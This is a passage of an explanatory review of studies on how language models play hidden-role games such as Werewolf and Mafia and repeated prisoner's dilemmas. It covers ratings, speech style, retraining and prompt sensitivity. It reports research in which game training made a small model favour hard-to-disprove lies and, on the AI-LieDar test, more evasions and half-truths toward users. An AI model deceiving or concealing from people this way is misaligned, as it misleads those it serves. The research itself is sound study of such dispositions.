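The plan relied on an honest player to confirm a lie and accounted for a power the other side held. It was impressive, but it doesn't show that Astra is ruthless towards its allies, since the Baron's death harmed the evil team very little. The move is also well known among human Mafia players, who call it "bussing", so the model's training text may contain many examples of it.

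In another of Patel's games, a minion played by Claude Opus 5.5 urged the village to execute her own Demon because she would inherit his role when he died. Two models from different developers therefore gave up an ally when the rules meant they lost little or gained by it, as any competent player would be expected to do. To test for a disposition, someone could give the minion a power that ends with its death and count how often each model still volunteers to be executed.

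Patel chose both games because they were striking, so they don't show how common such sacrifices are. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) provides some counts from 270 games of Werewolf. As a werewolf, GPT-5-mini never voted against its partner in 58 votes. GPT-4o did so in two of 65 votes (3 per cent) and GPT-4o-mini in five of 62 (8 per cent).

If GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as zero to five would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The five votes GPT-4o-mini cast against its partner may also have been mistakes rather than sacrifices. It was the weaker player, putting 67 per cent of its votes on a werewolf when it was a villager, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

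### What an Elo rating measures

Patel ranked the models by Elo, a rating system that comes from chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts the result. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected share of 50 per cent, and a 400-point gap gives the higher-rated player odds of ten to one. Astra, released in September 2026, is rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Astra's expected share against Opus 4.6 is therefore $1/(1 + 10^{-430/400})$, or about 92 per cent.

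That is a large improvement in seven months. But an Elo rating gives each model a single number, even though every game has two very different sides. Clocktower Radio, a separate league that plays mirrored games in each match, lists win rates for good and evil separately. Two of its leaders, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, are rated 1747 and 1743, so the formula predicts an even match. Kimi won 76 per cent of its games as good and 74 per cent as evil, while MiMo won 88 per cent as good and only 58 per cent as evil.

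MiMo had played 26 matches. If each contained one game on each side, it won 23 times as good and 15 times as evil. For any given model, chance would produce a gap that wide only a few times in a hundred, but the most unusual row on a leaderboard will often show a similar gap by chance. Even if the gap is real, MiMo may lose more as evil because it is bad at deceiving, because it holds back from deceiving, or for some other reason.

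A rating measures how well a model pursues the aim it has been given, while its dispositions show in what it does when that aim leaves it a choice. Tournament designers have good reason to remove that choice. In the poker competition that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran alongside Werewolf, the prompt told each model to maximise its expected winnings. They explain that without this instruction, a model could reasonably protect its money or try to be entertaining, and its results would understate its skill. But a study of dispositions would need to observe whether a model plays safe when nobody has told it what to maximise.

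For Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated separate strengths for each model as werewolf, seer, doctor and villager from about 31,500 games. A plain win rate would mix a model's skill with its luck in drawing roles. Patel fills each team with a single model to deal with a related problem, the luck of having good teammates. But each model then coordinates only with copies of itself, which may well come up with the same plans. A tournament with mixed evil teams would be a harder test of coordination.

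Even skill can be hard to infer from wins. *MINDGAMES*, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, attracted 944 agents from 76 teams, and one of its four games was a six-player version of Mafia. A small group of models made unusually many errors in that game, and *MINDGAMES* (2026) acknowledges that an agent's rank could therefore reflect how well it survived its opponents' failures as much as how well it deceived or reasoned. Formatting errors like those that left MiniMax's cards incomplete on NetMind's dating show would have helped the other players in a game like this.

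### How wolves talk

Cui and colleagues studied whether wolves have a recognisable way of speaking, using 150 twelve-player games in Chinese from a competition between 12 models. They compared 1,394 public statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, adjusting for the length of each statement and the model that produced it. They excluded seers from the comparison because seers report inspections and ordinary wolves have none to report.

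Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty, but the differences were tiny. For certainty, the adjusted gap was 0.074 dictionary matches per 100 words, or about one extra match in 1,350 words. Wolves also used more emphatic language, but this result depended almost entirely on the Chinese word *tai*, meaning "too". When Cui and colleagues removed that word from the dictionary, the gap fell from 0.139 to 0.002. The dictionary had counted *tai* as emotion even when a wolf was using it to weigh evidence, such as by calling two matching reports "too much of a coincidence".

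Three human annotators, who didn't know the speakers' roles, picked up more. They rated 392 statements on scales from 0 to 3 and scored wolves about 0.42 points higher for defending themselves at disproportionate length. Five language models guessed a speaker's side from a single statement with 61 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

None of this identifies lies, because a wolf can say something true and a villager can be wrong. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true, but they did run an experiment that bears on where the manner of speaking comes from. They took 200 moments when a villager had been about to speak and had six models write the speech from the same public conversation under different instructions. One version told the model that it was an ordinary villager and should speak normally, and another told it that it was a wolf and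 should speak as a villager would.

When given the wolf's identity, the models used 0.164 more certainty words per 100 words, an increase more than twice the gap in the competition games. The model and the conversation stayed the same, so the change must have come from the prompt. The identity and the request to imitate a villager changed together, so either might have caused it. In both cases, a wolf's confident tone looks like part of playing the wolf, and an observer who saw a model only in that role could easily mistake it for the model's temperament.

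### Replaying the same day

Differences in style affect a game only if the other players respond to them. A transcript can't show that they do, because a player who speaks more simply usually also says different things. Li and colleagues therefore replayed single days of Werewolf, changing one player's wording but keeping the content the same.

In their program, an agent's turn has two stages. It first chooses a speech act and its details, such as player 7 recommending that player 2 vote to execute player 1. The same model then puts this into a sentence, and the other players see only the sentence. An experimenter can therefore rewrite the sentence without changing the speech act.

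Li and colleagues first had DeepSeek's chat model play 30 ordinary seven-player games and saved a checkpoint at the start of each day. A checkpoint holds the game's state and public history, so the program can resume from it repeatedly. At each checkpoint, they made every living player the designated speaker in turn, which gave 289 combinations of player and day.

For each combination, the program replayed the day three times, with all the speaker's messages put into simpler English, paraphrased at the original level, or put into richer English. For example, one message said that a player had "suppressed" the seer's information. In the simple version, the player had "shut down the Seer's info", and in the rich one, the player had tried to "stifle" it. Automatic checks tested whether each rewrite kept the same players, reasons and recommended action. If a rewrite failed twice, the program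 delivered the original sentence.

As a resampled control, the program also replayed each day twice with nothing rewritten. With the three rewrites, that makes five replays for each of the 289 combinations, or 1,445. A second experiment varied the speaker's politeness, with four strategies and a control, each run twice. That added 2,890 replays, for a total of 4,335.

The main measure was the share of the other players' votes that differed from the original game. In the control, 14.2 per cent differed. If every vote were a choice between two suspects, a model that chose its favourite with a probability of about 0.92 would produce roughly this rate (2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15), so the agents were fairly decided.

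After a rewrite into simpler English, 16.3 per cent of votes changed, 2.1 percentage points more than in the control. The 95 per cent interval for that difference ran from −0.7 to +4.8 points, which includes zero. Nearly all of the changes were due to chance, but without the control an experimenter might have concluded that language models discriminate against players with a small vocabulary.

The paraphrase gave slightly steadier votes than the control. Simple English changed votes 4.2 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, and rich English 3.9 points more often. Both differences were significant at the 5 per cent level, but Li and colleagues had made 15 comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54 per cent. They used the Holm correction, which multiplies the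 smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. This raised the smallest p-value from 0.009 to 0.13, so no effect remained significant.

Politeness made no reliable difference either. Of the four strategies tested, one was blunt to everyone, one was friendly to everyone, and the other two set the tone according to how much the speaker trusted the listener. In this experiment's control, 16.0 per cent of votes changed, and the strategies moved this figure by between −1.4 and +1.0 points. The other players' trust in the speaker, rated from 1 to 10, shifted no more in the rewritten games than by chance.

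The resampled control is essential here because the study counts any difference from the original game as a changed vote, even a random one, so chance can only push the figure up. Studies that compare averages need such a control far less. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, for example, random variation made some speeches more confident and others less, and over 1,200 comparisons it largely cancelled out.

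Wording may still matter despite this result. Thirty games are too few to rule out an effect of a few percentage points, every agent was the same model, and each replay lasted a single day. The two researchers who checked the polite rewrites often disagreed about whether they kept the original meaning. Most importantly, Li and colleagues changed what one player said to the others, not the system prompts. A rewritten role description could still alter a game considerably. This would be easy to test by giving a werewolf a differently worded brief and replaying the day from the same checkpoint.

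In 30 further games without intervention, Li and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the agents' potentially offensive statements, such as accusations and disagreements, were blunt. The rate barely differed between werewolves (87 per cent) and villagers (88 per cent), so bluntness is more likely than the werewolves' confidence to be the model's own trait. It may still come from the program, which has the model turn a bare speech act into a sentence and gives it little reason to be polite.

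### Retraining a small model

These experiments changed what a model read, whereas retraining changes its weights, the numerical values it learned in its original training. If a strategy appears after retraining and the prompt is the same, the weights must be responsible for it.

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the hidden-role games Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, and kept three others for testing. In Undercover, most players share a secret word and a minority has a slightly different one. The opponent was Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger model from Google.

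The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then went through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to reward. In this second stage, the model played one seat, frozen copies of it from the imitation stage played its teammates, and Gemma played the other side. The reward depended on who won, with a penalty for replies that the program couldn't read.

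For each starting position, the program played the game eight times and compared the results. If $r_i$ is the reward in game $i$, the learning signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the model wins two of the eight games. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each win gets a signal of about +1.73 and each loss about −0.58. Training then makes every turn the model took in the two wins more likely and every turn in the six losses less likely. A pointless remark in a win gets the same credit as a decisive accusation, so it takes many games for training to favor the useful turns. Comparing games that share a starting position removes some of the luck of the deal.

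He and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement by prompting. They had GPT-5 study records of the untrained model's games and write a playbook for each game. The table gives the share of games that Qwen3-4B won against Gemma. Each figure is based on 360 games.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with playbook | 41.7% | 42.8% |
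| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After imitation and reinforcement | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The playbook added about 6 points on average over the six games. Training added 48 points on the games the model had practised and 16 on the games it hadn't. Imitation alone hardly helped with new games, so nearly all of the 16-point gain came from the reinforcement stage.

The 54.4 per cent is a best case, because He and colleagues report the main run at the point in training where it did best on new games. With further training, its win rate on practised games rose to 85.6 per cent, but its win rate on new games fell to 44.7. A repeat run reached 51.4 per cent on new games early on, then dropped to 38.1, no better than the untrained model. Ten shorter runs, each stopped at a fixed point, averaged 45.8 per cent on new games. The typical gain on new games is therefore closer to 7 points than to 16,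 and not much larger than the playbook's 4, although every run improved greatly on practised games.

### Learning to vote together and learning to lie

The two sides learned different things. On the majority side, the trained model shared information, called for votes against named players and coordinated with its teammates. In Werewolf, all the villagers voted for a werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 after imitation, and they won 36 of those 37. These skills carried over to games against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent the model had never played. The majority's win rate against it rose from 40.8 per cent after imitation to 57.2 per cent, about the same improvement as against Gemma.

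Reinforcement raised the hidden side's win rate against Gemma from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent, but its win rate against the unfamiliar opponent stayed at 37.5 per cent. The model had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular. If Gemma had been the only test opponent, a reader could easily have mistaken the improvement for a general skill at deception.

The hidden players also changed how they lied. The share of their speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 per cent after imitation to 34 per cent at the main checkpoint and 40 per cent with further training. Statements that the speaker knew to be false fell from 13 per cent to 8 and then 7. The reward favoured casting suspicion because the game record can contradict an invented fact but usually can't contradict a suspicion about an innocent player. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the speeches without being told which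 version of Qwen had produced them.

Some habits came and went within a single training run. Partway through, 45 per cent of the hidden players' speeches closely copied something an opponent had said, presumably because copying helped them blend in. By the end this had fallen to 3 per cent, so someone who had watched only the middle of training would have mistaken copying for a lasting trait.

He and colleagues also compared training a model in one seat with training it in every seat on its team. The model did equally well both ways on games it had practised, but with whole-team training its win rate on new games levelled off near 47 per cent. One possible reason is that copies of a model learn habits that work mainly with each other. If so, some of the coordination in Patel's tournament may also depend on every conspirator being the same model.

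### When winning is too vague a reward

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had less success rewarding wins. They trained a model in one seat across six games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 at one point but ended around 0.38. In most of the other games, it fluctuated without lasting improvement. A player can reason well and still lose because a teammate panics, so a single win or loss is weak evidence of which turns were good.

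The disagreement with He and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. They first trained their model to imitate winners, then compared eight games from the same starting position. Either step could make the signal from winning less noisy. Neither study varied these steps in a way that would show whether they explain the different results.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded models for two narrower abilities. The first was social reading, or working out hidden roles from public behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon, a game of secret saboteurs, and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. The second was social influence. In Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model, and voted again. Over training, the final vote matched the model's target outcome more often for all five models tested, with increases of 11 to 21 percentage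 points.

They also tested how much of this a prompt could achieve without training. Instructions to keep track of likely roles and to plan how to influence the other players raised the good side's win rate in Werewolf by between 3 and 13 points, depending on the model. Planning to influence others without first working out their roles could backfire. It lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, since a more persuasive villager with a wrong suspicion gets more innocent people executed.

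When Zhang and colleagues trained every player on the good side with combined rewards for reading and influence, the side's win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent. The trained model then played 100 games against each of nine opponents, and its win rate ranged from 72 per cent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 per cent against Qwen3-4B. As in the study by He and colleagues, the honest majority's skills held up well when the opponent changed. But the trained model still used the special instructions in these games, so the results reflect both the new weights and the prompt.

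### Strategies in the weights

When a retrained model outperforms its earlier version at a game it has never practised, with the same prompt and opponent, the improvement comes from its weights. The strategy also isn't tied to the names and rules of one game. In the new games that involve voting, the trained majority put 64 per cent of its votes on hidden players, compared with 47 per cent after imitation.

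The three unfamiliar games were also hidden-role games, so they can't show whether the strategy carries over to other kinds of game. He and colleagues also entered the retrained models in a tournament of 17 social games of many kinds. Qwen3-4B's rating rose by 42 points, but the improvement came from the hidden-role games. Its results in bluffing games and simple strategy games didn't change significantly, so getting better at hidden-role games doesn't necessarily make a model better at bargaining or more loyal.

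Retraining also helps to interpret the tournaments, where nobody can inspect how the models acquired their skills. A page of good advice changed the small models' results by only a few points, so a gap of 430 Elo points between two models that play by the same rules very likely reflects a difference in ability that comes from their weights. The evil role explains why Astra's Demon lied. Whether Astra would deceive anyone without that role is a separate question, which some researchers study by looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

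The closest these studies come to an answer is a test outside the games. He and colleagues tested their model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has some reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to. The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62 per cent of the conversations. This fell to 47 per cent after imitation training and to 31 per cent after the longest reinforcement training. Over the reinforcement stage, evasions and half-truths rose from 27 to 45 per cent, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

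The model kept its preference for deception that is hard to disprove in a setting with a different role, partner and task. This is stronger evidence of a disposition than any of the win rates, although it comes from one small model and the conversations still gave that model a motive to conceal.

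## Repeated games with many models and many wordings

Hidden-role games require some players to lie, whereas economists' games give players more choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied of these games, each player is free to cooperate or betray, and researchers can run the game thousands of times at little cost.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

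Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. That reason disappears if both know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten of ten, so both should defect there. If both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

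If the game can end after any round with probability $q$, the argument has no last round to start from. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone betrays it and then defects for good. The game lasts $1/q$ rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns $3/q$ points. Defecting throughout earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, or $5 + (1/q - 1)$ in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

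$$\frac{3}{q} \ge 4 + \frac{1}{q}, \quad \text{that is, when } q \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, cooperation earns 30 points on average and defection earns 14. If the chance is 75 per cent, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3.

### Twenty-five models and one wording

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the strongest case that models bring their own dispositions to such games. Affonso ran 51,906 trials of 38 games with 25 models from seven developers. Across the ten games that measure cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. People playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

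General ability probably doesn't explain the gap, because the models scored similarly in games where both players gain by coordinating. A preference for a particular word or position doesn't explain it either, because the program labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F and shuffled both the letters and their order. The models had no system prompt or persona.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the supporting table lists averages and ranges for each developer without comparing the developer's influence with that of model size or generation. In a rough check using the published rates for the three developers with at least six models each (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the developer accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in cooperation. Randomly shuffling the company labels would give about 11 per cent on average. The developer therefore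 seems to matter, but most of the variation is between models from the same company. For example, cooperation rates for OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent.

Cooperation rates also depend on the opponents. Affonso tested nine frontier models only against fixed programs, with one trial per pairing, while the other 16 models also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected. Its opponents cooperated 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the opponents of Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. The two models' response rates imply that, against opponents who cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time and Haiku 37 per cent, reducing the reported gap from 32 points to 12. This may overcorrect, since a player who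 cooperates also gets more cooperation back. GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation is easier to attribute to the model itself, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

Affonso also found that in ten-round games, some models kept cooperating to the end, some cooperated until the last round and then defected, and some defected throughout. The table shows the percentage of games in which each of five models cooperated.

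| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 54 per cent to zero is too sharp to be noise, and it comes exactly where punishment should, in theory, stop working. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, since people cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a known last round, but concedes that the model may not apply backward induction. A model that kept copying its opponent's previous move until the end would produce much the same figure. The patterns also don't divide neatly by company. GPT-4.1 behaved like Google's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell between two of the patterns.

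All of these results come from one wording of the games. Affonso planned versions with cover stories, stated goals and personalities but did not run them at scale. The study is good evidence that models differ under this prompt, but it can't show whether the same differences would appear under another.

### Strategic fingerprints

Players that behave very differently can have the same average cooperation rate. A player that cooperates every other round averages 50 per cent, as does one that always cooperates with half its opponents and never with the rest. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four small open models changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time, more often than if they had chosen by coin toss. When players could send a one-sentence message before play, they switched 18.9 per cent of the time.

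Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, describe a player by its "strategic fingerprint", which consists of the probability that it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They calculated the second probability, for example, by counting how often the model cooperated after rounds in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. The table gives the results from a tournament among three language models, a program that chose at random, and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy.

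| Model | After both cooperated | After being betrayed | After betraying | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |

The three models behave almost identically while both sides cooperate, but they differ after a betrayal. Claude 3 Haiku then cooperates again 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.1%. All three received the same prompts, so the wording can't explain the difference.

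However, the opponents can change these numbers. In another of the tournaments, GPT-4o mini played mostly against classic hand-written strategies, and its probability of cooperating after a betrayal was 0.155 instead of 0.473. A fingerprint accounts for only the previous round, but the model could read up to 20 earlier moves, so the same rule could produce very different fingerprints against different opponents. For example, if a model cooperates 60 per cent of the time after a first betrayal and 10 per cent of the time after a repeated one, its overall probability of cooperating after a betrayal is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 when seven in ten betrayals are first betrayals, but 0.15 when only one in ten is.

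The ranking of the models was more stable than their exact scores. GPT-4o mini forgave more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both tournaments. Affonso tested the same two models with a different prompt, and GPT-4o mini again cooperated more (50.3 per cent against 28.5) and forgave more. This repeated ranking is better evidence of a disposition than either study's exact figures.

These were small, cheap models even in 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024. Later models forgive much less. Affonso measured how often a model cooperated after its opponent defected, whether or not the model itself had cooperated. On that measure, Claude 3 Haiku would have to score between 0.397 and 0.626. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.045, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.088, GPT-5.4 0.048 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.028. The games and opponents differed, which may explain part of the drop, but the evidence that Claude forgives most defections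 comes from a model several generations old.

### The same payoffs in other words

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave agents the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and varied only its layout. The persona was a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list, or a table of labelled values, according to the team's earlier paper on the same experiments, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose version and 23.0 per cent with the bulleted list.

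Other versions of the prompt framed the game in terms of morality or risk, or presented the history of earlier rounds differently. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
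| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

In Affonso's study, the cooperation rates of the most and least cooperative of the 25 models differ by 70 percentage points. Changing the prompt's layout shifted two models' rates by more than that. It could also change which of two models is more cooperative. DeepSeek's rate hardly depends on the layout, so if it cooperates between 31 and 98 per cent of the time with the prose version, GPT-5.2 cooperates more than DeepSeek with prose and less with bullets.

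The comparison with Affonso needs two qualifications. First, both copies of GPT-5.2 received the new layout, and a defection by one could provoke the other. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed programs, the same layout change moved its cooperation by 27 points on average. Affonso's frontier models also played only fixed programs, so 27 points is the fairer figure to compare with the 70. Second, Affonso's models had no persona to lay out in different ways, and might be steadier without one.

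Changing the story seems to matter less than changing the persona. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows and is shared among everyone. When the researchers retold the game as a community project, Llama 3.3 70B's average contribution went from 93.5 to 94.0 per cent of the maximum. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed moderately more but remained far less cooperative than Llama. The researchers ran the retold version only once and the original five times, so they could have missed a modest effect.

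A model that behaves consistently when the story changes may still behave differently when the rules change, so relying on a single study can be badly misleading. In Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time, and more often after a defection than after cooperation. Llama may have contributed so much in *Corrupted by Reasoning* because that game let players join a group that could punish free-riders.

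Multiplying every payoff by the same number should make no difference to a player who wants the highest possible score. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested ten scales, from a hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times them. Averaged over five models, cooperation varied by 15.4 points between scales. The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts stated the player's objective differently from the others, so the differences between languages may come from that wording.

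Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma in five languages, using prompts translated with help from native speakers. Two Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents with cooperative personas cooperated in English but got the highest penalties in the other four languages. On an index of inconsistency across languages, Claude scored 0.79 and GPT-4o 0.37. The exact scores deserve caution because all the models are now old and the methods section lists Gemini 1.5 where the results report Claude. Penalties were generally lower when the agents didn't know the number of rounds, as theory predicts.

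Instructions about whose interests to serve have a large effect, as they should. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each model to write a strategy for either a collective or a selfish player and then turn it into code. They used four synonyms for each attitude and collected 512 strategies per model, attitude and game. They ran each strategy against all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player game lasting up to seven rounds. Every model therefore faced the same opponents' moves, which removes the problem with Affonso's rates.

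| Model, public goods game | Collective | Selfish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 60 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 25 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 58 points |

The models' cooperation rates differ by up to 29 points under the collective instruction and 6 under the selfish one. For Claude and GPT, switching the instruction changes the rate by about twice the largest difference between models. An instruction to be selfish is relevant to whether an agent cooperates, so this effect isn't a prompt artefact, but a cooperation rate reported without the instruction is nearly uninterpretable.

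Personas can even change behavior in the final round. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), two GPT-4o agents with cooperative personalities cooperated fully in the last round of every repeated game. Other pairings generally cooperated less than they did in one-shot games. If Affonso had found GPT-4o cooperating to the end, the model might have seemed to value cooperation for its own sake.

### How choosing a steady prompt hides instability

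Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies. Because they worried that a prompt praising defection would bias the results, they tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the most consistent one. That prompt names the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, so a model could recognise the game from the literature.

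Choosing the prompt wording that gives the most consistent results can make a model look steadier than it is. Suppose five reasonable wordings give cooperation rates of 95, 80, 60, 50 and 35 per cent. If researchers measure consistency by how often repeated runs agree, they would choose the first wording, because two runs of it differ only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent of the time. They would then report that the model cooperates 95 per cent of the time with little variation. But the average rate over the five wordings is 64 per cent, and two runs with wordings chosen independently at random would differ 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 46 per cent of the time.

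Choosing the steadiest prompt also pushes the cooperation rate towards an extreme. Random variation between two options is greatest at 50 per cent and disappears at 0 and 100, so the steadiest prompt will often make a model look strongly cooperative or strongly selfish. Singh and colleagues ran the tournament with 20 random seeds, which measures variation under the chosen prompt but not between prompts. They could have kept all the pilot prompts and reported the spread of results across them.

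### Drift between generations

Even a pattern that survives every rewording may disappear when the developer releases a new model. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini. Defection therefore rose from about 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 94 in GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Affonso writes that a user upgrading between those two models would get one that defects 33 times more often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation fell from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, an even smaller model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so OpenAI's models have not simply become less cooperative.

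By contrast, cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 in Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro breaks the upward trend the study describes. It cooperated only 35.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. (A figure caption in the study gives 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but the text and the table of results give 56.2.)

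*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found more continuity between generations. It repeated an earlier experiment with four newer models from three developers, using simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt favoured cooperation when the populations started balanced and the players made no random errors. Claude 4.6 was almost indistinguishable from its predecessor, and results differed more between developers than between generations. Affonso also found that the developer mattered and that recent Claude models were similar. But whether cooperation wins in a population is a coarser measure than how often a model cooperates, so it could miss a sizeable change in a model's behaviour.

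Training probably causes the drift. *Coopshift* (2026) compared 21 saved versions of open models, from three training stages in each of seven families, on the same 84 game configurations. It concludes that post-training amplifies a "memory curse", in which models cooperate less when they have a record of earlier rounds. If so, a change in post-training could shift cooperation from one model generation to the next.

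Drift between releases undermines claims about brands. Payne and Alloui-Cros described OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless, but within a year OpenAI's newest small models were the least cooperative in Affonso's study and Gemini 3 Flash was more cooperative than any OpenAI model. The claim that OpenAI's models are forgiving was true of some models for a while. Drift doesn't refute the claim that a particular model has a disposition, because a disposition belongs to one set of weights and the next release has different weights. Two independent studies, for example, support the claim that GPT-4o mini forgives more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even a model's name may not be precise enough, because a company can update the version behind it.

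### Can a disposition depend on framing?

It makes more sense to look for a disposition in a stable rule connecting situations to choices than in a constant cooperation rate, which hardly any strategy would produce everywhere. For example, a player that always copies its opponent's last move follows a single rule, but it cooperates constantly with a cooperator and almost never with a defector. The next step is to ask which features of the situation the rule responds to.

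Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that the game would end after each round, which should affect whether a model cooperates. As that chance rose from 10 to 25 to 75 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate went from 85 to 77 to 2 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's went from 88 to 87 to 96 per cent. By the earlier calculation, cooperating with an unforgiving partner earns more points than defecting when the chance is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75. Gemini's drop is therefore what we would expect from a player that consistently maximises points. GPT-4o mini's steadier rate does not show that it has the stronger disposition. Each tournament contained hundreds of matches but ran only once.

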